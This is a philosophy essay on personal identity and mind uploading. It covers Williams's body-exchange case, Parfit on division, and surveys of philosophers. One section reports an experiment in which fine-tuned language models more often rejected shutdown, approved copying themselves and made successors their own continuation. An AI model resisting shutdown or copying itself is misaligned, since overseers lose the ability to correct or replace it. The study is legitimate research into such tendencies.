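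Defenders of the process view can say that a pause interrupts the process, as rain can interrupt a cricket match that resumes the next day. Olson reports that Corabi and Schneider think material things can't have gaps in their existence. He can't follow their argument, but he suspects that if gaps are impossible, it is because a thing must cause itself to continue. A paused machine seems to meet this condition reasonably well, because the state in its memory when it stops produces the next state when it restarts. If technicians send that state to a new machine, outside causes contribute much more to the next state.

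Backups are a harder case. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious AI neighbour, Shriya, who pays for a backup once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made five months before. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke up in August, and she has to retake the knitting course she took in between.

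Schwitzgebel asks whether this is death or something more like amnesia. If the last backup had been made ten years earlier, or when Shriya was five, it would seem much more like death. He concludes that "death" and "same person" would become matters of degree for such beings, and that we would need new concepts and customs. For example, the first Shriya might have promised in July to give lectures in China. Perhaps the restored Shriya should keep the promise, but a Shriya restored as a five-year-old presumably shouldn't have to.

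Amnesia is a misleading comparison, though, because an amnesiac did the things she has forgotten. Schwitzgebel imagines the restored Shriya defending herself against a charge for a crime committed in July. She argues that if technicians had started her in a second body right after the March backup, she would not be guilty of what the other Shriya did in July, and that the only difference in the actual case is that they waited. This is a good argument, and it suggests that the two Shriyas are branches from a common past, even though they were never alive at the same time.

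The non-branching clause leads to a contradiction here if it excludes only rivals who exist at the same time. In July only one being is continuous with the Shriya of March, so she is the Shriya of March. In late August only the restored Shriya is continuous with the Shriya of March, so she is the Shriya of March too. By transitivity, the restored Shriya is the Shriya of July. But none of the restored Shriya's mental states came from July, so the psychological criterion also implies that she isn't.

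Walker would worry about letting her off. If the law treated every replica as a new person, a murderer who expected to survive replication could kill his enemy, step into a replicator and come out legally innocent. Walker takes this as a reason to reject bodily theories. It is a reason for the law to hold replicas responsible, but the law could do that without deciding whether they are the same people as the originals, much as it can require heirs to pay debts they didn't incur.

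The program view gives the strangest result in the case of the thousand machines. If one machine's occupant is in agony and another's is asleep, the program view implies that a single person is both in agony and asleep. Someone could reply that she is in agony in one place and asleep in another, as one novel can be torn in one library and intact in another. But the sleeping occupant feels nothing, and it is hard to see what makes the pain hers.

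One machine could also hold many people. Companies already run language models so that an apparent speaker need not stay on one machine. They load the same weights, the numbers set by training that the model's output depends on, onto many computers, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different computers. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the candidates for what a user is talking to: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of it, or a "thread" that carries the conversation from one piece of hardware to the next. Chalmers favours the thread in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* and calls such things "quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they have genuine minds.

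*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a thread to an online shopping cart, which a customer can use reliably even though no single machine contains it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects this approach to persistence, which he associates with Parfit. In a passage quoted in *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, he says that the same ten underlying systems might produce one user's "friend" along with millions of other characters.

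If Ruth were in a computer, a thread of this sort seems the best candidate for what she would be. It is a particular process, so it can change, and it can also move between processors. But a thread can fork, since someone could save the state of Ruth's process and continue it on two machines. We could then no longer use the pattern view's way of avoiding the problem of two successors.

### Training a model to say what it is

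We might hope to find out by asking the machine. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, show how easily training can change the answer. They define five "self-conceptions", each with its own conditions for being the same self and for ceasing to exist:

- *Weights*: the model is its trained parameters, wherever they run, and ends when no copy is left.
- *Instance*: it is one running process, and a replay of the same conversation would be someone else.
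- *Family*: it is the whole lineage of related models, including successors.
- *Goal*: it is its objective, so any system with that objective is the same self.
- *Preference*: it is its stable preferences, so anything with those preferences is the same self.

Hao and Ho compare Weights with animalism because both identify the self with a physical object. But an animalist would not say that an exact duplicate of Ruth's body was Ruth, whereas under Weights any copy of the right parameters counts as the same self. Weights is therefore more like Moravec's pattern.

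Hao and Ho trained five openly available models on each conception, which produced 25 variants. Each variant learned from 1,200 questions and answers about what it was and what would end it. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention, a value judgment or a claim to be conscious. In one of the hypothetical choices they then gave the variants, a maintainer proposed to end a single feature of the system, such as its parameters or its running process. Each kind of variant rejected the proposal to end what it had learned to call itself more often than the original models did. The increase was 45 percentage points for Weights, 52 for Instance, 27 for Family, 8 for Goal and 24 for Preference. The variants mostly became less resistant to other changes.

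Other choices involved a second system exactly like the first. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Training | Called the identical system itself | Accepted shutdown if the identical system took over | Accepted shutdown if an unrelated system took over | Approved making a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
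| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The first column is unsurprising because the training supplied the definitions, but the others are more interesting because no training example mentioned a preference for surviving or being copied. When they could configure a more capable successor, the variants trained on Family, Goal or Preference made it their own continuation in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with 4% for the untrained models. In most of the other responses, the successor was an independent system that followed the human operator.

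The models gave single answers to imaginary proposals, and none could copy itself or prevent a shutdown. Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. Some comparisons with the untrained models are shaky because one of the five usually declined to answer, reaching a decision about replacing its parameters in only 9 of 64 attempts.

The experiment measures how models describe themselves and what they choose in such scenarios, not what they are. Hao and Ho say their findings do not imply that the models are conscious or have a self beyond these descriptions. The same model gave incompatible accounts of itself after different training, so we can't tell from its answers which account is true. If technicians could train the machine in the clinic to say "I am Ruth" as easily as "I am a process that started on Tuesday", Ruth's family would learn nothing from hearing either.

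## Whether judgements about imagined cases can be trusted

Since nobody has uploaded a human, philosophers rely on imagined cases such as the brain transplant and the teletransporter. They describe a case, ask who the resulting person is, and prefer theories that give the answer most of us find obvious. This method works only if our answers depend on what happens in the case and not on how the philosopher describes it. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) described one procedure in two ways and found that they led to different answers.

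### An exchange of bodies, or torture

In Williams's case, a machine extracts the information from the brains of two people, here called Ann and Beth, and puts each woman's information into the other's brain. Afterwards, the person with Beth's body has Ann's character and seems to remember Ann's life, and the person with Ann's body seems to remember Beth's. Although Williams favours the view that each woman stays with her body, he allows that memories could survive a procedure like this. He thinks it would be an exaggeration to insist that a man couldn't remember his past if doctors had stored the information from his brain in a device, repaired or even renewed the brain, and then put the information back.

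The experimenter announces beforehand that he will give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks each woman to choose, selfishly, who should get what. Ann wants the money to go to the person with Beth's body, and Beth wants it to go to the person with Ann's. Suppose he then tortures the person with Beth's body, who protests that this isn't what she chose. The person with Ann's body is pleased with the money and with the wise choice she remembers making. It seems that Ann is now in Beth's body and has been unlucky.

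Other choices support the same description. If Ann had asked for the money to go to her old body, and the experimenter had agreed, the person with Beth's body would have to admit that she had chosen this outcome, though she didn't want it. If Ann had instead hoped that the procedure would rid her of her anxiety, and Beth that it would rid her of some terrible memories, each would complain afterwards that she still had her old problem. So it seems that Ann should identify herself with her memories and character, not her body.

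Now suppose that a man who has Ann in his power tells her that he will torture her tomorrow. She is frightened. He adds that he will first make her forget this warning, and then that she will forget everything else she now remembers, but neither comforts her. Next he says that she will have impressions of a quite different past, and finally that he will copy these from the brain of another living woman. Williams thinks that Ann should still be afraid, since she now expects to be deranged as well as tortured.

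But this is just one side of the exchange with Beth. When we think of the procedure as an exchange, Ann seems to have a selfish reason to choose torture for the person with her old body, but she dreads that same outcome when we think of the procedure as something that will happen to her before she is tortured.

deRosset (2025), in lecture notes on the paper, states the reasoning behind the exchange version roughly like this:

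1. It is rational for Ann to hope that the person with Beth's body gets the money rather than the torture only if Ann is that person.
2. It is rational for Ann to hope this.
3. Therefore, Ann is the person with Beth's body.

The torture version supports a parallel argument. It is rational for Ann to fear the pain of the person with her own body only if she is that person. It is rational for her to fear it, so she is that person. Both arguments are valid, but Ann can't be two people, so at least one premise is false.

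### Six cases

The torture version may be misleading, because the torturer keeps saying "you" and never mentions that another woman will end up with Ann's memories. Williams replies that Ann seems able to follow the torturer's "you" at every step. Some fears do depend on a person's psychology. A woman terrified of heights needn't dread being on a mountain if someone will cure her of the terror first. But pain hardly depends on character or belief, so the torture will hurt whatever Ann believes about her past.

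To see whether it matters that the torturer leaves out the other woman, Williams imagines six cases, each of which ends with the torture:

1. An operation gives Ann total amnesia.
2. It also changes her character.
3. It changes her character and gives her fictitious memories that don't fit anyone's life.
4. The new character and memories are like Beth's.
5. The operator copies them from Beth's brain, leaving Beth as she was.
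6. The operator also puts Ann's character and memories into Beth.

Ann has good reason to be afraid in case 1, and none of the later changes seems to remove that reason. Case 6 is the exchange, but it differs from case 5 only in what happens to someone else. So if Ann should fear the pain in case 5, it is hard to see why she should stop fearing it in case 6.

A psychological theorist will answer that in case 6 Ann has reappeared in Beth's body. Williams points out that the person with Ann's body is exactly the same in cases 5 and 6. If she isn't Ann in case 6, it seems she isn't Ann in case 5 either, which would mean Ann doesn't exist in case 5. We would then have to say where in the series Ann ceased to exist.

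A closest-continuer theorist can say that the person with Ann's body is Ann in case 5 but not in case 6, where there is a better candidate. Williams considers a version of this reply in which we simply decide whom to call Ann. He thinks lawyers could reasonably settle who owns property this way, but he can't see how someone's reason for calling another person "Ann" could make it rational for Ann to redirect her fear.

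He also doubts that it helps to call some cases borderline. If Ann knew that one of five people was going to be hurt, she could hope that it would be someone else. If there is no fact about whether she is the one who will be hurt, she has nothing to hope for. She can't imagine the pain from the inside without assuming that it will be hers, and if she decides she can't imagine it this way, she seems to assume that it won't be hers.

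Williams admits he doesn't know which choice would be wise, but he thinks the exchange version is artificially neat. The experimenter could have stopped at case 5, or gone on to make two people with Ann's memories. He picked the outcome we would be most inclined to call an exchange of bodies. The principle that Ann can fear future pain, whatever psychological changes precede it, seems more straightforward. Williams tentatively concludes that Ann should pass the torture to the person with Beth's body, though he says this would be risky.

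### Replies to Williams

The six cases resemble the paradox of the heap, since each change seems too small to make a difference. Parfit's combined spectrum shows that we can't always trust a conclusion reached this way.

Perry discussed Williams's work in a 1976 review, which he later reworked into an essay on "The Self and the Future", according to the bibliography at Philosophie.ch. A memory theorist like Perry can object to Williams's first case because "total amnesia" is ambiguous. A woman with amnesia may be unable to recall her past while her brain still holds traces of it, and she usually keeps her language, her skills and much of her temperament. On Parfit's definitions she might still be strongly connected to her earlier self, in which case Ann would be right to fear the pain. But if the operation destroys every trace, and then her character too, psychological theorists will say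 that Ann no longer exists. Williams can't assume that Ann should still be afraid without assuming that these theorists are wrong.

This is a good reply to the argument, but it may not remove the fear. Someone can understand that the operation will leave no trace of her memories and character and still feel that the pain will be hers. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) suggests that a reader's existing commitment to a criterion of identity can influence how they respond to the torture version. If so, a philosopher's lack of fear for Ann may only reflect the theory that philosopher already holds.

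Williams also noticed that the two versions reverse the common assumption that people emphasise the mind when they think about themselves and the body when they think about others. The exchange version, which favours psychology, describes Ann and Beth from the outside, while the torture version, which favours the body, is about what one should expect for oneself. *Williams on the self and the future* (Ninan 2021) concentrates on this contrast, and the version of the paper published in 2022 concludes that the case supports the simple view of personal identity. If Ann can imagine waking up in either body, that may suggest that neither physical nor psychological continuity settles who she is, but it doesn't show that both outcomes are possible, because people can imagine impossible things.

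Theodore Sider suggests instead that ordinary thought contains two concepts of a persisting person, and that neither is the official one. In that case, "Will the machine be Ruth?" might have two correct answers. Beck (1998), in *Back to the self and the future*, reports that almost all writers think Williams's case has significant implications but few agree on what they are, and that some have taken the case as a threat to the method of thought experiments.

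*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* explains that if either bodily or psychological continuity is enough for survival, the other can't be necessary. People who judge each to be sufficient in one case and necessary in another therefore contradict themselves, perhaps because of some cognitive bias. This is a reason to distrust at least one of the judgements, but it doesn't show which one. Williams himself thought the judgement in favour of the body was the stronger.

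### Experiments on ordinary judgments

Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity*, tested whether people who aren't philosophers also change their answers, and found that framing does affect whether people think survival requires keeping one's psychological characteristics. When the question was abstract and open-ended, participants tended to say that these characteristics were important, and they largely still said so after considering a concrete case that suggested otherwise. In another case, surgeons moved the brain of a patient called Jim into a different body. Participants judged that the patient was "still Jim" if his memories were preserved, but not if they were erased. Since Jim's brain was there either way, this is evidence against the view that we are brains, to the extent that such judgements are evidence.

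Berniūnas and Dranseika, in *Folk concepts of person and identity*, reply with evidence that people do not consider psychological continuity necessary for identity. They argue that people may still see an individual as the same one after a transformation, even if they no longer see that individual as a person. They also doubt that the experiments adequately distinguish numerical from qualitative identity.

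This doubt is especially serious for research on moral character. In *The Essential Moral Self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) note that earlier studies had found that memory loss affects judgments of identity, but hadn't compared memory with other mental traits. They made that comparison and found that moral traits mattered most. A video about their work, *Philosophy (Psychology): Personal Identity*, explains that people think losing a common trait like niceness changes someone far more than losing a highly unusual taste, such as a liking for watermelon infused with beef juice.

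Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom have suggested that participants who agree with "John is no longer the same person" may mean something more like "he's not himself today". Similarly, a husband who says that his cruel wife isn't the person he married doesn't mean that she has died. If we took the finding literally as one about survival, a scan that preserved all of Ruth's memories but made her cruel would be worse for her survival than one that erased her memories of childhood.

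*One—But Not the Same* makes a similar point about Reid's brave officer. We might doubt that the general is the "same person" as the boy, but if we say that *he* stole apples as a boy and *he* became a general in old age, we have already described the boy and the general as numerically one.

Researchers have tried to avoid the ambiguous phrase. In one set of experiments, 1,525 participants considered accidents that split someone into two continuers, and some divided compensation money between them. This is better evidence of what people think each continuer is owed than of which continuer, if either, is the original person, because money, unlike numerical identity, can be shared.

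Sara Weaver and John Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), tested the assumption that a person can't be in two places at once. In several studies, participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at the same time. This suggests ordinary people would find Cerullo's branching identity less strange than most philosophers do. But Williams's argument about Guy Fawkes rests on the logic of identity, not on what most people would say. Perhaps the participants meant "same person" in something like Walker's sense, in which two copies of *Hamlet* are the same play.

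Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) studied moral attitudes to uploading in *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* People who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared more about purity, were more likely to condemn it, while people familiar with science fiction were more likely to approve. Condemning uploading isn't the same as thinking that it kills its users, but the same traits might influence both judgements. That would be a reason to distrust judgements about survival, since someone's familiarity with science fiction is unlikely to affect whether Ruth would survive.

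### Surveys of philosophers

Philosophers at least know the difference between numerical and qualitative identity. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about personal identity in the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rest were undecided, rejected the options or gave some other reply.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
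|---|---|---|
| Psychological view | 34% | 44% |
| Biological view | 17% | 19% |
| Further-fact view | 12% | 15% |
| Teletransportation is survival | 36% | 35% |
| Teletransportation is death | 31% | 40% |
| Mind uploading is survival | not asked | 28% |
| Mind uploading is death | not asked | 54% |

The 2020 survey covered a wider population of philosophers, so the differences between the columns needn't mean that anyone had changed their mind.

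In 2009, people's answers about teletransportation were closely related to their theories. Among supporters of a psychological view, 67% called it survival and 22% called it death. Among supporters of a biological view, the figures were 12% and 70%, and among believers in a further fact they were 33% and 47%. This roughly fits Chalmers's view that biological theorists are likely to be pessimistic about teletransportation and psychological theorists more optimistic. The 22% of psychological theorists who called it death need not have been confused, because the traveller does die on the narrow reading of the psychological criterion.

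In the 2020 survey, fewer philosophers answered "survival" for uploading than for teletransportation. But the uploading question, which described a brain "replaced by digital emulation", combines the two issues that Olson separates. A philosopher might have answered "death" because she thinks the emulation would be someone else, or because she thinks it wouldn't be conscious. The wording also leaves unclear whether the replacement would be gradual or sudden, which matters to anyone who agrees with Weber that we could survive one and not the other.

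### How much weight the judgments can bear

The 54% does not measure how likely Ruth is to die. A majority opinion among doctors can be good evidence that a treatment works, because doctors have seen what happened to earlier patients. None of these philosophers has seen what happens to a patient who is uploaded. Even a successful upload would not show whether Ruth had survived, since the machine would say that it had survived whether or not it was Ruth.

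The answers also can't provide much independent support for the theories. If someone accepts a biological view and therefore says that teletransportation is death, her answer isn't further evidence for that view. The survey figures show that the answers and theories are correlated, but not which came first.

Still, the disagreement matters more for some arguments than for others. The case for psychological theories depends heavily on judging that the prince has moved into the cobbler's body, or that Brown goes with his brain. If a different description of the same events can reverse such judgements, they are weaker evidence than they seem. The torture version is no more reliable, because it starts with an amnesia that we can easily imagine surviving and asks us to keep the same fear as the changes become more extreme. The same problem also weakens Walker's case of the aliens who replace us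 every night. His readers imagine people who have already gone on with their lives after the replacements, and might answer differently if told that aliens would vaporize them tonight.

Reid's objection to the memory criterion derives a contradiction from the criterion itself, so it doesn't depend on framing in the same way. The argument that there would be too many thinkers in Ruth's chair doesn't require us to imagine an operation. Philosophers dispute some premises of both arguments, but neither argument rests on how we feel about a fictional patient.

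More experience might not make our judgements reliable either. Chalmers predicts that when people have friends and relatives with partly uploaded brains who behave normally, few will seriously think that those people lack consciousness. People might also come to accept that their friends had survived. But the friends would behave just as normally if they were new people with inherited memories, so getting used to them wouldn't show whether they had survived.

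## Whether survival needs identity

Parfit thinks that a later person could give Ruth everything she has reason to want from survival without being her. In his view, Relation R is what mainly matters, and it usually accompanies identity but can hold without it. If he is right, Ruth doesn't need to answer the hardest question about her scan, which is whether the machine would be her.

### Hume's bundle of perceptions

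Parfit's position builds on reductionism, the view that a person's persistence consists only in physical and psychological facts. An early source of this view is David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), excerpted in Perry's collection. Hume reports that whenever he looks for his self, he finds only a particular perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. He concludes that a person is a bundle of perceptions that follow one another very quickly. He argues that we think of the bundle as one lasting thing because the perceptions resemble and cause one another. He compares it to a republic, which can replace all its citizens and change its laws and still be the same republic. He also says that many of the finer questions about personal identity are really about grammar.

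Hume soon had doubts. In an appendix of 1740, which Perry excerpts under the heading "Second Thoughts", he admits that he can't explain what unites the perceptions in a bundle. He still believes that each perception is a distinct thing, and that we never perceive a real connection between distinct things. He says there would be no difficulty if perceptions belonged to some simple, lasting substance, but he can't find one. Scholars disagree about exactly what troubled him. One problem for any bundle theory is explaining why a pain belongs to Ruth's bundle and not her neighbour's.

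Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* gives two ways a reductionist could explain why experiences belong to one person. They might be states of the same brain, or they might be linked by relations such as memory and intention. Only the second explanation allows a person to move from a brain to a computer.

Reductionists can accept that people exist. Parfit quotes Buddhist texts that deny this, but he thinks that people exist in the way that nations do. A nation isn't the same thing as its citizens and territory, but it doesn't exist separately from them either. Similarly, if someone knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, she learns only what we can call them when she hears that they form a copse.

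### Parfit's argument from division

Parfit's main argument uses the operation that produces Lefty and Righty, each with half of Ruth's brain. He compares it with one in which surgeons transplant only one half and destroy the other. The argument goes like this:

1. If only one half is transplanted, Ruth survives as the patient who wakes up, and her relation to that patient contains everything that matters in survival.
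2. If both halves are transplanted, her relation to Lefty is in itself the same as her relation to the single patient would have been.
3. Righty's existence can't remove what matters from Ruth's relation to Lefty.
4. So Ruth's relation to Lefty contains everything that matters in survival, and so does her relation to Righty.
5. Ruth is neither Lefty nor Righty.
6. Therefore, identity is not what matters in survival.

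Parfit defends the third premise, which may seem the easiest to doubt because Ruth would no longer exist after the second operation. He replies that she would be gone only because two patients would be related to her in this way. He imagines a community in which every child is born a twin and suffers psychological damage if the other twin dies. Parents there believe that it is very important for a child to have a twin. When triplets are born, they lack twins only because each has two siblings. It would be silly for their parents to grieve, because what mattered was having at least one sibling.

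Ruth might still dislike the idea of dividing, since two people with her memories would have to share her friends and her job, and she might not want there to be two of her. Parfit accepts that division may not be quite as good as ordinary survival, but not that it is as bad as death. He compares it to being married twice, which might not be as good as being married once but is not the same as being single.

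### Whether only the underlying facts can matter

Parfit's second argument doesn't rely on cases where a person divides. He says that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those others can matter. Since identity just consists in physical and psychological continuity, he concludes that it can't matter in itself. Mark Johnston calls this an "Argument from Below". He prefers to argue from above that if survival matters, the continuities matter too, because they make up survival.

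Parfit's example of brain surgery shows how the dispute affects gradual replacement. All of Ruth's brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill her, and surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates. They could do this in a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of her brain and inserting new cells, or they could remove all the old cells before inserting any new ones. The new cells are the same either way. On the view that Ruth needs the same brain to survive, the first procedure saves her and the second kills her. Parfit thinks the order of removing and inserting couldn't matter that much. He concludes that if this is the only difference between her surviving and her ceasing to exist, then her ceasing to exist doesn't matter.

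Parfit's reason is that what matters is what happens, not how we describe it. Suppose Ruth knows that she will be seasick on a ferry. She might wonder whether seasickness counts as pain, but the answer won't change how she feels on the crossing. Parfit thinks that once she knows all the facts about continuity, asking whether the patient will be *her* is a question of this kind. He thinks consciousness is different. However much we know about a wriggling insect's nerves, he thinks it is still a real question whether the insect is in agony or feels nothing. So even if it doesn't matter whether a machine is Ruth, it could still matter enormously whether the machine feels anything.

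Johnston objects that if physicalism is true, everything consists in facts about particles, which don't matter in themselves, so Parfit's argument would imply that nothing matters. Parfit replies that his argument concerns a closer relation than the one between facts about particles and all other facts. We could know how every particle in someone's body moves, and understand all our concepts, without being able to work out whether she was in pain. But if we knew about her continuities with a later person, we could work out everything there was to know about identity.

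This answer helps, but some facts of the closer kind seem to matter. A ball crossing a painted line is unimportant in itself, and anyone who knows the rules of football can work out that it is a goal. Yet the goal matters to the players. Parfit could reply that a goal also consists in facts about the rules and what the players want, which explain why it matters. But Johnston could then say that people's lifelong concern for their own futures helps explain why survival matters. The argument from division seems stronger, because it doesn't rely on a general principle about what can be important.

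### Replies on behalf of identity

David Lewis agrees with Parfit that Relation R is what matters, but he also keeps the common-sense view that identity matters, because he thinks the two always coincide. He thinks two people shared Ruth's body all along, and that one survives as Lefty and the other as Righty. He therefore rejects the premise that the original person is neither patient.

Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, argues that identity and Relation R still do not coincide. Suppose that Lefty dies a week after the operation and Righty lives for forty years. On Lewis's theory, Lefty and Righty both existed before the operation and shared all their mental states, so Lefty already had Relation R to Righty's next forty years. Lefty therefore had forty years of what matters to look forward to if Relation R is what matters, but only a week if identity is.

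Lewis answers in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) that Lefty could not have wanted only Lefty to survive. The two people shared every thought, so the most ordinary desire they could have was "let us survive". This could mean the weaker "let at least one of us survive" or the stronger "let all of us survive". Lefty's death frustrates the stronger desire for both of them, yet Righty clearly has what matters, so Lewis concludes that the weaker desire is the relevant one. He adds that we must all have this weaker desire, even if we never expect to divide.

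Lewis illustrates the weaker desire with an insurance scheme from a science fiction novel. Technicians record the customer's mind from time to time, and if she dies in an accident, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Someone who finds this satisfactory, apart from the change of body, has the weaker desire. But if Ruth says that she wants to be alive next year, she would hardly be satisfied to hear that someone who used to share her body will be alive then. Lewis makes identity and Relation R coincide by substituting the weaker desire for the one Ruth expressed.

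Perry mostly agrees with Parfit in *The Importance of Being Identical* (1976), despite its title. He thinks identity matters only because it normally comes with special relationships between a person's present and future. Parfit explains that they agree about two unusual cases. If technicians destroy Ruth and make a replica, Perry says the replica is not Ruth, but that being replaced in this way is as good as surviving. If her brain continues without any of her psychology, Perry says she still exists but has lost what matters. Perry therefore doesn't need to reject any premise of the argument from division. On his view, Ruth could accept that the machine will be someone else and still have the scan.

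Ernest Sosa defends the importance of identity without giving up reductionism. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) describes Sosa's example of a man who loves cubes but doesn't care about being six-sided or having square faces. When the man discovers that cubes just are solids with six square faces, Sosa thinks he should start to value such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Likewise, someone who discovers that identity is non-branching continuity should value non-branching continuity. Sosa therefore thinks that a second patient can make a difference to what matters, and that Ruth loses something important if there are two.

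Weir replies with a different example. Suppose someone values amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. She can reasonably value it less. Parfit thinks we are in her position, because we value survival on the assumption that identity is something deeper than continuity. This seems right about some people, but not obviously about everyone. A mother who learns that her child is made entirely of atoms has no reason to love him less, even if she used to think he had a soul. The bigger problem for Sosa is that the second patient does nothing to the first. It is hard to believe that a successful operation could be as bad as death because another operation, in a different theatre, also succeeded.

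Johnston avoids this by letting Ruth extend her selfish concern to both patients. He thinks this is reasonable in such a strange case, and so accepts Parfit's verdict about division. But he rejects Parfit's general conclusion, because he doesn't think the case shows that identity is unimportant in ordinary life. His view may be sensible for people who will never divide, but as Weir points out, it is of little use to people who want to be uploaded, because they are planning for strange cases.

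Trenton Merricks, whom Olson lists with Sosa as a defender of identity, gives a more direct reply. He thinks that a future person has what matters for Ruth if it is appropriate for her to anticipate that person's experiences from the inside and to care about them selfishly. He argues that this is appropriate because she will be that person. Since he doesn't think identity consists in continuity, he can reject the premise that Ruth's relation to Lefty is the same as her relation to the single patient. If she is the single patient but not Lefty, her relation to Lefty lacks what matters.

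Parfit's arguments against this all assume reductionism. But if Merricks is right, whether the machine would be Ruth matters as much as she feared, and he can't help her answer that question because he can't tell her which procedures she would survive.

### Five more years or a copy

Identity is all or nothing, but psychological connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit thinks this matters even in ordinary lives. Most people care less about their distant future simply because it is distant. Someone might instead care less about it because fewer of her present hopes, loves and ideals will survive that long. Parfit argues that her attitude can't be irrational if Relation R is what matters. He concedes that it may be against her long-term self-interest, because every part of a life counts equally toward self-interest.

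Suppose Ruth has a disease that will kill her in five years but leave her well until then. A clinic offers, today only, to scan her brain, which would destroy it, and run a copy that would last 200 years. Assume that the copy would be conscious and that every year of either life would be equally pleasant.

If Ruth cares about Relation R, she might count each year in proportion to how many of her present psychological links are left. Let *c* be the share of links at the start and *d* the share of the remaining links that disappear each year. The total value of *N* years is then the sum of *c*(1 − *d*)ᵗ for each year from *t* = 0 to *t* = *N* − 1. Suppose that people ordinarily lose 2% of their links each year. The clinic offers three copies:

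- A close copy starts with 90% of Ruth's links and loses 2% a year.
- An altered copy starts with only 10% of her links and loses 2% a year.
- An upgraded copy starts with 90% of her links and loses 20% a year.

The table gives the value of each option in years of Ruth's life. Its middle columns are for someone who cares only about identity.

| Option | Identity, if she is an animal | Identity, on the wide psychological criterion | Relation R, weighted by connectedness |
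|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary years | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Close copy for 200 years | 0 | 200 | 44 |
| Altered copy for 200 years | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Upgraded copy for 200 years | 0 | 200 | 4.5 |

An animalist who cares about identity should take the five years, whatever the clinic offers. Someone who accepts the wide reading of the psychological criterion should choose the close copy or the upgraded copy, and has no reason to prefer one to the other. If she cares about Relation R instead, the close copy is worth about nine times as much as five ordinary years, but the other two are worth about the same as staying as she is. Whether someone who cares about Relation R should want to be copied therefore depends on the copy.

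The percentages are invented, and other ways of counting are possible. Relation R also includes psychological continuity, which has no degrees, so Ruth might give the upgraded copy's later years more weight than this. She might also be glad to lose some links. For example, if she hates being impatient, she might prefer a copy without her impatience to an exact one. An enhancement needn't destroy any links, since a copy that could speak twenty more languages might still have all her memories and plans. But if engineers kept adding abilities until Ruth's memories were a millionth of what the machine knew, it would be odd to say that she had lost nothing she cared about, even though the number of links would be the same.

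Lewis, by contrast, thinks identity requires connectedness as well as continuity. *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001) explains that, on his view, a body that lived long enough would eventually embody someone else. On his theory, the clinic can't promise anyone two centuries of survival just by keeping one machine running.

Someone who cares about identity but isn't sure which theory is true might compare expected years of life. If there is more than a 1 in 40 chance that the close copy would be Ruth, the copy gives her more expected years than living with the disease. But this calculation may not persuade her, because few people would take a drug that had a 97% chance of killing them today, even if it gave survivors two centuries.

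Parfit's attitude is less simple than the last column suggests. He imagines a traveller whose replica is already on Mars while he stays on Earth with a damaged heart and only a few days to live. Parfit thinks that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, and he denies that this traveller's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death. But he admits that if he knew his replica would take up his life, he would not *look forward* to that life. He suspects that this kind of anticipation rests on an illusion, even when he anticipates his own future. Ruth may agree with his argument and still be unable to look forward to the copy's first morning.

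### The transhumanist's dilemma

Weir turns Parfit's view against people who want to become machines. Transhumanists promise that we ourselves will escape death. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for example, describes a wonderful life and is signed "Your Possible Future Self". But when transhumanists explain how we could get there, they often say that a person is only a pattern of information or a chain of psychological continuity. Weir argues that the promise and the explanation conflict:

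1. The usual reason for wanting to become a machine assumes that one's own future existence matters greatly.
2. If reductionism is true, one's own future existence doesn't matter in that way.
3. So the usual reason for wanting to become a machine requires reductionism to be false.
4. The usual reason for thinking it possible to become a machine requires reductionism to be true.
5. Therefore, the two reasons can't be combined.

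The second premise is Parfit's, and a transhumanist could try to reject it using replies from Sosa, Johnston or Lewis. Weir thinks none of these replies works, and they do seem too weak to support the promise. On Sosa's view, the transhumanist would have to warn customers that a second copy is as bad as death. Johnston's reply sets aside the cases that interest customers. On Lewis's view, the transhumanist can promise only that someone who shares a customer's present thoughts will survive.

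A transhumanist could instead reject reductionism and argue that we would survive anyway, and the obvious way to do so is with Chalmers's gradual replacement argument. Weir answers that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. This example doesn't show that silicon would fail, because we have an independent reason to think that nobody could live with a Lego brain, and we have no such reason to doubt silicon if it does everything that neurons do. Even so, people who think identity depends on a further fact can't use what silicon does to show whether that fact would still hold after the replacement.

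Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will find out which procedures people survive. Weir replies that if identity is independent of the physical and psychological facts, an AI couldn't work it out from those facts. He adds that transhumanists have only engineers to rely on, whereas religious believers can trust God to bring the right person into the next world. His argument against relying on AI is good if the AI would have only physical and psychological facts to work with. A superintelligence might still discover that reductionism is true, but that would again cast doubt on the usual reason for wanting to be uploaded.

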